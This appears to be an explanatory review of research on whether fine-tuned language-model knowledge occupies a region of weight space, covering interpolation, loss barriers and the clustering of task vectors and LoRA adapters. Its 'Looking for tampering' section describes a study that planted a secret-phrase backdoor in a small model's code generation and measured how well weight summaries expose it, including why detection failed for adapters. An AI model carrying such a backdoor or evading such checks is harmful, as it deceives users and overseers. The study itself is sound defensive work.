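# Does fine-tuning store knowledge as a region in weight space? Evidence from interpolation and weight-space analysis

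## Weight space, fine-tuning and what "region" means

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, its weights. If each weight is treated as a coordinate, the whole list is a point in a space with one dimension per weight, called weight space. Any other setting of the same network's weights is another point in that space. RoBERTa-base, a language model from 2019, has roughly 120 million weights, so each version of it is a point with that many coordinates. In *Knowledge is a Region in Weight Space for Finetuned Language Models*, Gueta, Venezian and colleagues (2023) argued that what such a model learns from extra training on a particular dataset corresponds to a region of this space, not to one point.

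### Loss, pretraining and fine-tuning

Most networks work in layers. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) uses the simplest design as its model case. In this design, a layer multiplies a list of numbers z by a matrix of weights W, adds another list of weights b and applies a fixed non-linear function σ to each result. The output, σ(Wz + b), is the input to the next layer. The numbers between the network's input and its final output are the values of its hidden units.

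Training lowers the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones on a set of examples. For a given architecture and dataset, every point in weight space has a loss, so we can picture a landscape where good models lie on low ground. The standard training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), moves the point downhill in many small steps, each based on a small random batch of examples. Two runs that start at the same point but draw their batches in a different order will therefore usually end at different points.

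Language models go through this process at least twice. In pretraining, developers train the network on a very large body of general text, and the result is the base model. In fine-tuning they carry on from the base model's weights with a much smaller dataset, for instance film reviews with a label that marks each one as favourable or not. The change in the weights is the task vector. Ilharco and colleagues, in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), define it as

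τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(base)

where θ stands for all of a model's weights and the subtraction runs weight by weight. A task, in their sense, is a dataset together with a loss function. Adding the whole of τ to the base model gives back the fine-tuned model, and subtracting it pushes the base model the opposite way.

### Lines, hulls and barriers

Given two models with weights θ₁ and θ₂, interpolation builds a new model from a weighted average of the two:

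θ(α) = αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂, with α between 0 and 1

At α = ½ the new model is the plain average of the two. As α goes from 0 to 1, the new model moves in a straight line from θ₂ to θ₁. Values of α outside that range extrapolate the line past one of its ends. With k models, the average becomes α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ + … + αₖθₖ, where no coefficient is negative and the coefficients add up to one. These averages form the convex hull of the models, which is a line segment for two models and a filled triangle for three. Its centroid is the average in which every coefficient is 1/k. Researchers compute these points directly from the models' weights and then measure their loss, so training need not have passed through any of them.

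The loss barrier expresses how far the loss rises on the way from one model to another, and researchers compute it in more than one way. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, take the highest error anywhere on the line and subtract the mean of the two end errors. Written for a loss L, that is

[max over α of L(θ(α))] − ½[L(θ₁) + L(θ₂)]

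Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, subtract something different at each point, namely the value that a steady change from one end loss to the other would give there, and take the largest excess:

max over α of { L(θ(α)) − [αL(θ₁) + (1 − α)L(θ₂)] }

Suppose the two ends have losses of 0.30 and 0.40 and the loss peaks halfway at 0.50. Frankle's formula subtracts the mean of the end losses, which is 0.35. Entezari's subtracts the value on a straight line between the end losses, which is also 0.35 at the midpoint, so both formulas give 0.15. (Entezari and colleagues measure only the midpoint in practice, because they found that searching over every α changed the result by less than 0.0001.) The formulas differ if the loss instead climbs steadily from 0.30 to 0.40. Frankle's then gives 0.05 and Entezari's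 gives zero, which is why Entezari and colleagues prefer theirs. Song and Zheng (2026) subtract the higher of the two end losses instead in their survey, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*.

| Loss along the line from 0.30 to 0.40 | Frankle and colleagues | Entezari and colleagues | Song and Zheng |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak of 0.50 halfway | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Even climb | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
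| Dip to 0.25 halfway | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

Both older formulas are still in use. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, use Frankle's, with the condition that the two end losses be about equal, while *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) uses Entezari's. The choice hardly matters for two runs on the same data, but it does for models fine-tuned on different data, because their losses on any one test may be far apart and Frankle's barrier is always at least half that difference. The dip in the table also shows that none of these measures detects when a model in the middle is better than both ends. Gueta and colleagues claim such improvements, so one has to look at the losses as well as the barrier.

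Two models are linearly connected if there is no appreciable barrier between them. The threshold for "appreciable" is a convention. Frankle and colleagues, for example, test 30 evenly spaced values of α and ignore rises in error below 2%.

A basin is a connected area of low loss surrounded by higher loss. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, note that the literature often uses the word loosely and offer a stricter definition. They define a basin as a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Within the set, the loss must differ from its mean by at most a small amount ε on average. Just beyond the edge, the average loss must exceed that mean by at least 2ε. Connectedness is a much weaker condition than convexity. A crescent-shaped valley, for example, is connected, but the straight line between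 its tips passes through an area of higher loss.

### Why straight lines between networks usually fail

Averaging the weights of two good networks need not produce a good network. Neyshabur and colleagues attribute this to the non-linear, layered structure of the function. For example, take a network with one input x and one hidden unit, whose output is v·σ(wx), where σ turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others alone. For positive x, the output is 4x both when w = 1 and v = 4 and when w = 4 and v = 1. The average of these two networks has w = v = 2.5, and its output is 6.25x. The weights of successive layers multiply each other, so averaging them separately does not average the networks' outputs.

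The order of the hidden units causes more trouble. A network with two hidden units and output σ(w₁x) + σ(w₂x) computes the absolute value of x when w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1. Swapping the units, so that w₁ = −1 and w₂ = 1, leaves the function the same but moves the point in weight space. Halfway between the two points both weights are zero, so averaging the two networks gives one that outputs zero for every x.

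The same swap works in a network of any size. If P is a matrix that reorders the units of a layer, we replace W with PW and b with Pb in that layer, then multiply the next layer's weights by the transpose of P to undo the reordering. Because σ acts on each unit separately, the output stays the same for every input. Ainsworth and colleagues, who credit Hecht-Nielsen (1990) with the observation, count about 10^3498 equivalent orderings for a plain network with three layers of 512 units, and about 10^55109 for ResNet-50, a common image classifier. Their upper estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe is 10^82. Distance in weight space alone is therefore a poor guide to difference in behaviour. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) treats this kind of symmetry as the main thing that gives weight space its shape, but regards turning such descriptions into predictions as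 work still to do.

Rescaling, as in the 4x example, seems to matter less in practice because SGD tends towards balanced weights. Entezari and colleagues therefore focused on the order of hidden units, and conjectured that most SGD solutions are linearly connected once their units are in matching order. Ainsworth and colleagues then wrote algorithms that search for a matching order, and used them to remove the barrier between independently trained ResNets on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. However, Kiss and colleagues note that this needed networks 16 to 32 times wider than the usual design, and Ainsworth and colleagues constructed artificial solutions, of a kind SGD does not normally reach, that no reordering could connect. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* found that sufficient width can make the average of two networks as good as the originals without any reordering.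 The order of hidden units therefore explains much of the barrier, but probably not all of it. According to Song and Zheng, models fine-tuned from the same base model largely avoid the problem because they inherit the same order.

### From curved paths to straight ones

Researchers found indirect low-loss paths between separately trained networks before anyone found a way to keep loss low along the straight line. Freeman and Bruna did this for small networks in 2016, and two groups independently did it for modern image classifiers in 2018. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, trained two networks from different random starting points and joined them by a path with a single movable bend. They repeatedly picked a random point on the path and shifted the bend to lower the loss there. Accuracy was nearly constant along the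 finished path. On the straight line between two VGG-16 networks, however, test error on CIFAR-10 reached 90% in the middle, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes.

In *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018) used a method from molecular physics to connect pairs of trained networks. They placed a chain of intermediate networks between each pair and adjusted the chain to lower the loss along it. The trained networks differed in their behavior, since the sets of test images that two of them misclassified overlapped by at most 70%. The loss still stayed almost constant along the paths, and Draxler and colleagues concluded that good solutions lie on one connected low-loss surface rather than in separate valleys.

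If almost any two good networks are joined by some low-loss curve, finding such a curve tells us little about what the two networks have in common. Neyshabur and colleagues therefore defined a basin using only straight lines. The earliest example of a straight low-loss path that Frankle and colleagues could cite came from Nagarajan and Kolter in 2019, who trained small networks from the same starting point on separate parts of a dataset of handwritten digits.

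Frankle and colleagues tested how much training two runs must share to end up linearly connected. They trained image classifiers for some number of steps, copied each one, and finished training both copies with different random batches. When they made the copies at the start, error on the line between the finished networks rose to the level of guessing for every network except the smallest. ResNet-20 copies that shared the first 3% of training ended up linearly connected, as did ResNet-50 copies that shared the first 20%. In two of the smaller networks, giving the copies a full-length run after the split produced indistinguishable results, which suggests that having less time to drift apart is not the only reason late copies stay connected. Fine-tuning from one base model is an extreme case of shared early training, and Neyshabur and colleagues found no barrier between image models that began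 from the same pretrained weights.

### Two meanings of "region"

Gueta and colleagues use "region" to mean a set of points in weight space, where each point is a complete model. Other researchers use the word for a group of weights inside one network. *DPI* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a model briefly on a task, ranks its weights by how far each has moved, and calls the top-ranked weights, typically 1 to 5% of the total, the task's "core parameter region". *Unveiling Linguistic Regions in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a "core linguistic" region of about 1% of a model's weights. Removing the top 3% of weights in that paper's ranking raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, above 40,000 in 11 languages.

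"Weight subset" is a clearer name for such a group, because it is a choice of coordinates, whereas a region is a range of positions. Finding that 1% of the weights carry a skill does not show whether nearby settings of those weights would work as well. Nor does a wide low-loss region imply that a skill sits in a few weights, or that copying those weights into the base model (grafting) would transfer it. Still, a finding about a subset can help describe the shape of a region. *Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that altering a single weight of LLaMA-13B could seriously damage its command of language. The low-loss region around that model would then be narrow along one of its 13 billion directions, at least for changes as large as those in the experiment.

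### Ability at a task and knowledge of facts

"Knowledge" in the title of the 2023 paper should also be read narrowly, as ability at a task. Gueta and colleagues used 36 English classification datasets, with tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another or whether a text is positive. They scored each model by linear probing, which means they froze its body, replaced its output layer, trained only the new layer on the dataset in question and measured the loss on test examples. A low loss means that the body represents the text in a way that lets a simple classifier sort it. The experiments did not test whether a model can recall facts, such as Paris being the capital of France.

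Facts of that sort can be written as triplets, such as (France, capital-of, Paris). *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025), for example, studies where fine-tuning stores them. *Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models* found that better linguistic competence did not necessarily come with more knowledge, which is some evidence that the two kinds of learning can happen separately.

However, the separation is not clean. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) used public intermediate versions of two OLMo models to follow 230 facts through training, asking for each fact in six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. If a model kept one shared record of a fact, then being able to retrieve it in one format should mean being able to retrieve it in any other format the model had mastered. The models could not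 do this in 47.9% of the testable cases for the smaller model and 50.3% for the larger. In related models, they also found small sets of components specific to one fact in one format. In representative results on countries' official languages, disabling such a set cut performance on its target by 29% to 89% and changed performance elsewhere by at most 8%. What a model knows therefore depends partly on how the question is asked, and a result about classification cannot simply be carried over to facts.

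Gueta and colleagues claim that models fine-tuned from one base model on similar data end up close together in weight space, and that loss on the corresponding tasks is low throughout the models' convex hull and rises soon beyond it. The question is how well the measurements support this claim, and whether the region exists because fine-tuning put an ability there or because the base model was already close to it.

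## Grouping fine-tuned models by their weights

If fine-tuning on a dataset takes a model to a particular region of weight space, it should be possible to tell from the model's weights alone which dataset was used. Gueta and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning RoBERTa-base many times and using an algorithm to group the resulting models by their weights. For the main test, they used 12 of their 36 datasets, taken from GLUE and SuperGLUE, two standard collections of language tests. The tasks include judging whether a sentence is grammatical and whether two questions mean the same thing.

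They fine-tuned on each dataset with 20 random seeds. All 20 runs used the same examples, but the seed changed their order and the starting weights of the new output layer. They measured the similarity between the task vectors of each pair of finished models, then grouped the models with spectral clustering, which treats the similarities as links of varying strength in a network and divides the network where the links are weak. They set the number of clusters to 12 but did not give the algorithm the dataset each model was trained on. They then labeled each cluster with its most common dataset. This label was correct for 98% of the models, and nine of the 12 clusters matched a dataset exactly.

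The paper's counts of models and datasets are inconsistent. Twelve datasets with 20 seeds each make 240 models, but the paper reports 280, which would take 14 datasets. The text excludes CoPA, a small dataset about cause and effect, because its results were unstable, yet the appendix includes it in a list of 13 datasets, and it also appears in the cluster plot. The 280 is probably the mistake. With 14 equally large groups of models and only 12 clusters, at most 240 of the 280 models (86%) could match their cluster's label, so an accuracy of 98% is possible only if nearly all the models came from 12 datasets.

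### Direction and distance

The result depends on how one measures similarity. Gueta and colleagues used the cosine of the angle between two task vectors:

cos(τ₁, τ₂) = (τ₁ · τ₂) / (‖τ₁‖ ‖τ₂‖)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products, and ‖τ‖ is a vector's length. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two points, gave no clear clusters.

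A network with three weights shows how this can happen. Suppose two runs on one dataset give the task vectors (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1), and a third run on another dataset gives (0, 1, 3). The first two have a cosine of 0.9 and lie 1.4 apart, so both cosine and Euclidean distance pair them correctly. If the first run goes three times as far in the same direction, to (9, 3, 0), its cosine with the second is still 0.9, but the distance between them grows to 6.8. The second run is only 3.7 from the third, so Euclidean distance would wrongly pair those two, although their cosine is just 0.3.

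Gueta and colleagues think something like this happened in their experiment, because weights tend to grow during training regardless of the data. Subtracting the base model first also matters, because fine-tuning changes the weights far less than pretraining does. Without the subtraction, all the models would point in almost the same direction. Even a weak resemblance is noticeable after it, since two random directions in 120 million dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.0001.

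The clustering shows that fine-tuning on the same data moves models in similar directions from the base model, which qualifies the claim that they end up close together. Their distances from the base model may differ considerably. In that case they form a shape more like a cone than a ball, and two models in the same cluster can be farther apart than two from different clusters.

### Tasks, domains and the amount of data

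Gueta and colleagues next tested three broader families, each containing several datasets for one task: natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), topic classification or sentiment classification. They fine-tuned five models on each dataset and grouped the models into three clusters. This time 90% of the models were in the right cluster. They then added a fourth family, made up of datasets of Twitter posts, and grouped the models into four clusters. The table gives the F1 score for each family, a measure from 0 to 100 that is high only if a cluster contains most of the family's models and few others.

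| Clusters requested | Inference | Topic | Sentiment | Twitter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three, without Twitter | 100 | 87 | 83 | – | 90 |
| Four, with Twitter | 100 | 61 | 71 | 30 | 65 |

The Twitter models did not form a group of their own and were mixed into two of the others. The Twitter datasets share a source of text but cover different tasks: emotions, emoji, irony, offensive language, hate speech and sentiment. The Twitter sentiment dataset also belongs to the sentiment family. Gueta and colleagues suggest that the regions for domains may overlap with the regions for tasks, which they consider more likely than domains having no regions. Their experiment cannot decide between the two because the algorithm puts each model into exactly one cluster, so it could not have found an overlap.

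The datasets differ greatly in size, and more data could push a model farther, so Gueta and colleagues tested whether size explained the clusters. They took the nine datasets with at least 3,000 training examples and fine-tuned models on samples of 200, 400, 800, 1,600 and 3,000. When they asked for nine clusters, the models grouped by dataset in all but one case. When they asked for five, the number of sample sizes, the models still did not group by size. Models from the same dataset resembled each other even at the smallest sample sizes, though less clearly. So the kind of data determines the direction a model moves in, and a few hundred examples are enough. The amount of data may affect how far the model moves, which cosine similarity does not measure because it ignores length.

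### Low-rank adapters

Much of the later work on this question uses adapters instead of whole models. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the base model and trains a small addition to it. For a weight matrix W, the adapter consists of two thin matrices, B and A, and the adapted model uses W + BA in place of W. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, B might have 1,000 rows and 8 columns, and A 8 rows and 1,000 columns, where 8 is the adapter's rank. That leaves 16,000 numbers to train instead of a million. Training usually starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the adapted model is initially identical to the base model (Zhu, Greenewald and colleagues, 2024, *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models*).

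Because adapters are small, people share them freely, and according to Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Adapters as Data*, public repositories now hold hundreds of thousands. The obvious way to compare two of them is to write out all the numbers in B and A as one long list and treat the list as a vector. Xu, Sethi and colleagues (2025), in *Delta Activations*, found that this works badly. They trained 15 adapters on each of three base models with 7 to 9 billion weights. There were five subjects (law, mathematics, medicine, common sense and programming), with one dataset for each, and they trained three adapters per subject on separate samples of 3,000 examples. They scored the grouping with the silhouette score,

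s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is a model's average distance to the others in its own group and b its average distance to the nearest other group. The score is 1 for perfect groups, and below zero when models are on average closer to another group than to their own. The flattened adapters scored −0.043. Since each subject had a single dataset, this was a test of grouping by dataset, which had been the easy case for Gueta and colleagues.

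The main reason is probably that the update is the product BA, and many pairs of B and A give the same product. For example, flipping the sign of every number in both B and A leaves BA unchanged but reverses the direction of the flattened list, so its cosine with the original is −1. More generally, for any invertible matrix G, the pair BG and G⁻¹A gives the same update as B and A. *Extracting information from fine-tuned weights* (2025) accounts for such symmetries by treating all the settings that compute the same function as one point.

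Zhu and colleagues showed that the problem arises in ordinary training. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with LoRA on one task from five random initializations, then on four different tasks, using both shared and separate initializations. After training, the B matrices were similar when the task was the same. The A matrices were similar only when they had the same initialization, whatever the task. About half of a flattened adapter may therefore reflect little more than its random initialization. The B matrices are hard to compare too, because each column of B is paired with a row of A, and those rows differ between initializations. A collection of adapters that all start from the same A largely avoids this problem.

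Flattened adapters can still be useful for grouping tasks. In *Towards Modular LLMs by Building and Reusing a Library of LoRAs*, Ostapenko, Su and colleagues (2024) took pairs of tasks and trained an adapter on each task separately and another on their combined data. Tasks gained more from joint training when their separate adapters had a higher cosine similarity. The researchers then grouped 256 tasks by adapter similarity and trained one adapter per group, which improved results for the same amount of computation.

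This is compatible with the negative silhouette score. Suppose all adapters have length 1, with a cosine of 0.1 between adapters in the same group and 0 between adapters in different groups. In a space with millions of dimensions, a cosine of 0.1 is a clear signal, and across many pairs it would produce a correlation. But the distances would be 1.34 within a group and 1.41 between groups, so the silhouette score would be only 0.05. Small differences in length could easily push it below zero.

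### Predicting properties from weights

Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, dealt with the problem of equivalent pairs directly. They rewrite each update as a sum of simple parts,

BA = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

where each part has an input direction v, an output direction u and a strength σ. This is the singular value decomposition, and apart from the choice of signs, which they fix by a rule, it normally comes out the same for every pair B and A with the same product. A neural network then takes these parts as its input and learns to predict something about the adapter. It never runs the adapted model.

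The experiments used collections of 10,000 to 20,000 adapters, with a tenth of each collection kept for testing. In one collection, each adapter was trained to generate images of a particular celebrity from 21 photographs, and the network had to predict 40 attributes of the person, such as grey hair. It reached an average F1 of 50, while three standard networks that used the raw numbers in B and A reached between 6 and 16. In another collection, each adapter was trained on a single short comment, and the network had to predict the emotions in it. Its average F1 was only 5.7, and the other networks did worse, so training on one short comment seems to leave a very faint trace in the weights.

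The network was better at predicting how well an adapter performs. For 10,000 adapters trained on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the predicted and actual accuracies had a correlation of 0.99. But these adapters all had the same training data and differed in settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. The predictions may have relied on the effects of those settings, perhaps the size of the update, rather than on anything specific to science questions. Han and colleagues also used the network, without further training, to search a pool of 1,296 adapters for those trained on the same task as a given one. It scored 66 out of 100 on a standard measure of search quality, against 36 for plain cosine similarity between flattened adapters. For GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, cosine similarity scored higher, 33 to 25.

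*Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (Rane, 2026) tested the harder task of recognising the subject of a dataset that the classifier was not trained on. Rane trained 36 adapters on Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, two for each of 18 datasets covering medicine, programming, mathematics, languages other than English, and creative writing. Rane then trained a simple classifier on 17 of the datasets and tested whether it could identify the subject of the eighteenth, repeating this for every dataset. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The classifier was right 42% of the time using the weights, 61% using the models' activations (the values of their hidden units) on a fixed set of neutral prompts, and 64% using the text the models wrote in reply. The margin of error for the weights ran from 19% to 64%, which includes the 20% expected from guessing, so that result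 may be luck.

When the task was instead to identify which of the 18 datasets a model was fine-tuned on, given another run on the same dataset, a classifier using only the weights was 100% accurate. This held even when Rane drew a fresh sample of the dataset for the third run, so the classifier must have picked up something about the dataset as a whole and not just particular examples. But recognizing a dataset is much easier than identifying what it has in common with others on the same subject.

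Rane considers the weak result for weights consistent with the poor clustering that Xu and colleagues found, but the causes are probably different. Rane reduced each adapter to 48 numbers that describe how large the update is, how its strength is spread over its parts and which layers it affects. These numbers avoid the problem of equivalent pairs, but they leave out all information about direction, which separated the tasks for Gueta and colleagues. They also depend on the adapter's rank. When Rane tested a classifier trained on rank-16 adapters on five rank-64 adapters, it assigned all five to medicine.

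A small experiment in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) also suggests that adapters trained for different goals differ in the direction of their weight changes. Paul trained adapters for a 3-billion-weight Llama model to prefer answers that people had rejected as either harmful or unhelpful. In a pilot with six adapters, measures of size did not distinguish the two kinds. In the main experiment, Paul multiplied out BA, flattened the result and found the direction along which the adapters varied most. That direction separated the two kinds perfectly and was unrelated to training length. The two kinds were also trained on different data, so the direction may reflect the subject matter as much as the training goal.

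These experiments suggest that fine-tuned models can be grouped by their raw weights when they share a base model and a set of coordinates, when the comparison preserves direction, and when the new models come from the same training method as the old ones. Gueta and colleagues met these conditions because they fine-tuned one base model with one set of training settings and could compare each weight with its counterpart.

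### Looking for tampering

One practical use would be to check a model from an outside supplier for hidden behaviour. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 270M, a small language model, to write code that contacts websites. Some versions had a backdoor that made the code contact an address ending in ".invalid" instead of the requested one if the request contained a secret phrase. A script compared the weights before and after fine-tuning and listed on one page the words that the change affected most. GPT-6 Astra, a large language model, had to decide from this page and a description of the intended change whether the new version did anything else that mattered for security.

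It flagged 40 of 47 versions with the backdoor and 7 of 320 without it. When Bulut removed the lines of the page that showed the new address, it flagged none of the 47. The language model may not have been necessary. A short set of fixed rules applied to the same page also caught 40, with 26 false alarms instead of 7, and the difference between the two methods over all the tests was not statistically significant.

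GPT-6 Astra flagged none of the 48 LoRA adapters that had the backdoor, although the backdoor worked in them. When the page listed changes in the model's predictions on six example tasks instead of changes in its weights, GPT-6 Astra flagged 41 of the 48. The weight-based page failed because half of it was empty and the other half listed the telltale word for only seven of the adapters. The empty half described the final layer's feed-forward block, which these adapters do not change. A different summary of the same weights might have worked better.

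Bulut also trained harmless versions on just as many ".invalid" addresses, but only in answers to requests for them. The word turned up on 2 of 736 pages. The base model could already write such addresses on request, so training had little to change. The weights reflect what training changed in the model, which can be much less than the training data contained.

### A trace of the data and an ability

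Fine-tuned knowledge occupies a region only if other models in the same area can also do the task, and identifying a model's training data from its weights doesn't test this. Rane's classifier used 48 numbers that depend on the strength of each part of an adapter but not on its direction. If we kept the strengths and replaced all the directions with random ones, the classifier would still identify the right dataset, even though the model would almost certainly have lost what it learned.

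Paul made some adapters without any training, by writing a chosen direction directly into the weights. A classifier trained to tell harmful adapters from normal ones rated all of these as closer to normal than any of the harmful ones. But the untrained adapters had ruined the model, which could only repeat itself.

Experiments with image models show that the effect of changing the weights depends on the direction of the change. Grävinghoff and colleagues worked with thousands of adapters that each draw one face. They found a direction in the raw weights associated with baldness, and moving an adapter along it made the hair recede while the rest of the face stayed the same. But when they added enough random noise to the weights, the faces turned into texture. Gueta and colleagues accordingly measured the performance of models between the fine-tuned ones separately.

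## Testing the models that lie between fine-tuned models

A model halfway between two fine-tuned models has no training task of its own, and the two fine-tuned models may have been trained on different tasks. For example, a model trained on MNLI, a large natural language inference dataset, assigns one of three labels to a pair of sentences, while a model trained on SST-2 labels sentences from film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. Their output layers differ in size, so neither model can be tested on the other's task without changes, and there is no obvious way to average the two layers. Gueta and colleagues got around this by interpolating only the models' bodies and giving each body a new output layer.

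### Scoring a body with a new output layer

Gueta and colleagues score each body by linear probing, so they train only the new layer. If ω stands for the weights of the body and φ for those of the output layer, the loss on a dataset is

loss(ω) = l(φ*, ω; test data), where φ* is the φ that minimises l(φ, ω; training data)

Training one linear layer on top of a fixed body is a convex problem, so different runs cannot get stuck in separate local minima, and repeated runs gave similar results. The method can test any body on any of the 36 datasets. It also removes an irrelevant difference between the fine-tuning runs, which each began with a different random output layer.

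The new layer can hide damage done by interpolation by repairing it. Suppose two fine-tuned bodies both give favourable reviews a score of 1 and unfavourable ones a score of 0, and both output layers put the dividing line at 0.5. Averaging the bodies might shrink the scores to 0.3 and 0. With the line still at 0.5, the averaged model would call every review unfavourable. A new output layer would move the line to 0.15 and classify every review correctly. Researchers would therefore measure a high barrier with the original output layers but none with the new one.

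The method in *REPAIR* (2022) corrects distortions like this by renormalising the values of hidden units inside interpolated networks, and Song and Zheng conclude that many reported failures of linear connectivity are correctable statistical artifacts of this kind. But extra training cannot fix every interpolated network. In *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), two projectors, small networks that turn an image model's output into input for a language model, were trained on the same data from different random starting weights. At the midpoint between them, the score for describing images fell from about 80 to 0.7, even though every interpolated projector was tuned further before the test.

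Gueta and colleagues point out that for a fine-tuned model on its own task, the new loss equals the original one. This doesn't apply to an interpolated model, which has no output layer that was trained together with its body. Finding out whether their results depend on the new layer requires experiments that kept the original output layers.

### Lines between pairs of models

Gueta and colleagues took five models fine-tuned on MNLI and used MNLI to test points along the line between each of the 10 pairs. They then paired each of the five with five models fine-tuned on ESNLI, another inference dataset, and measured the average loss along these 25 lines over their inference datasets except ANLI, whose examples are designed to make models trained for inference fail. Finally, they paired the MNLI models with five SST-2 models and measured the average loss along those 25 lines over the GLUE and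 SuperGLUE datasets from their main clustering test.

On average, the interpolated models did about as well as the fine-tuned ones or better in all three tests, and the loss was often lowest between the ends. The differences were small. On the lines between MNLI and ESNLI, the average loss stayed between roughly 0.15 and 0.165, so the best point improved on the ends by at most about 10%. The 25 pairs were also made from only 10 models, so they are far from 25 independent tests, and an average can hide a barrier on a few of the lines. Gueta and colleagues mention that in 2022 Juneja and colleagues found several basins for a single dataset.

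A lower loss doesn't always mean more correct answers. If a two-label classifier is always 99% confident and is right nine times in ten, its cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is 0.47. If it gave the same answers with 90% confidence, its loss would fall to 0.33 but its accuracy wouldn't change. Averaging could lower the loss in this way if it made models less overconfident. In *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025), some interpolated classifiers had a lower loss than the models at the ends, but the loss still had a bump along the line, where accuracy dropped.

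### Samples from the convex hull

The lines between five models are only the edges of their convex hull, so Gueta and colleagues also sampled points from the inside. They compared groups of models by the probability of beating (PB), which is the share of all pairings in which a model i from one group has a loss no higher than a model j from the other:

PB = average over i and j of 1{loss(ωᵢ) ≤ loss(ωⱼ)}

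Here 1{…} is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Two equally good groups would score about 50%. The comparison involved the fine-tuned models, samples from their hull, and a group of outsiders that differed from level to level.

| Level | Fine-tuned models | Outsiders | Fine-tuned beat outsiders | Hull beat outsiders | Hull beat fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | MNLI | Models fine-tuned on the other GLUE and SuperGLUE datasets | 100% | 100% | 88% |
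| Task | Inference datasets | Models fine-tuned on datasets for other tasks | 75.3% | 100% | 96.7% |
| General | GLUE and SuperGLUE datasets | Base model moved in random directions | 89.8% | 100% | 90% |

Hull models beat outsiders 100% of the time in every row, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. At the dataset level, the outsiders had no training on MNLI, so beating them on MNLI shows only that averaging did not ruin the MNLI models. At the general level, the outsiders were copies of the base model moved in a random direction by the average length of the task vectors. The unmodified base model was not among them, so the comparison does not show whether hull models are better than the base model itself.

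The comparison with the fine-tuned models is more interesting because they are the corners of the hull. But at the task and general levels, each was trained on one dataset and then judged by its average performance across many. The inference models did worse than outside models in about a quarter of the comparisons on inference tasks. Gueta and colleagues suspect that this is partly due to WNLI, an inference dataset that behaved differently from the others. A hull sample mixes many models, so a few poor ones affect it little.

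Gueta and colleagues also drew few samples, only as many as there were fine-tuned models in the group. For MNLI, they compared five hull models with five fine-tuned ones, so 88% means that the hull models had 22 wins in 25 comparisons. If all ten models were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the hull would occur about 3% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because the hull models are averages of the fine-tuned models they are compared with. With larger groups, uniform samples also cluster near the middle of the hull. If the task-level group contained five runs on each of the six inference datasets, the largest of the 30 models' weights in a sample would average only 13%. The task-level result is therefore little evidence about points near the corners.

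### Two tasks with the original output layers

*Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models* (Qin, Qian and colleagues, 2022) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that the solutions for different tasks are disconnected, but did so without refitting the output layer. Qin and colleagues pretrained a RoBERTa-base model from scratch, saved it at several stages, and fine-tuned separate copies of each saved version on MNLI and SST-2. Each fine-tuned model performed near chance on the other task (about 33% for MNLI and 50% for SST-2).

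Gueta and colleagues reply that this is why they introduced the new output layer. Fine-tuning on MNLI never teaches a model to produce SST-2's labels, so its answers would be near chance even if its body separated favourable from unfavourable reviews perfectly. The reply is sound, but it narrows the claim. The claim is now that a linear layer can learn either task from the body of a model between an MNLI model and an SST-2 model, not that the model itself can do both. A linear layer may already be able to do this to some extent with the base model's body.

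"Disconnected" is also a misleading word for what Qin and colleagues found. If accuracy on SST-2 climbs steadily from 50% at one end of a line to a high value at the other, Entezari's formula gives no barrier. A real gap between the tasks would be a stretch of the line where the model does badly on both. Qin and colleagues found no such stretch for the version with the most pretraining (60,000 steps), and the range of points that do well on both tasks widened with more pretraining.

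Their experiments on a single task help to answer the worry about the new output layer, because they used T5-base, a language model that writes its answers as text and so needs no separate output layer for each task. They fine-tuned two copies with different orders of the training data, tested 24 points on the line between them, and repeated this three times. Accuracy did not drop appreciably. Nor did it drop appreciably when they added different random noise to the starting weights, or when they trained each copy on a separate half of MNLI. Because the two halves shared no examples, the connection between those models cannot come from memorising the same examples.

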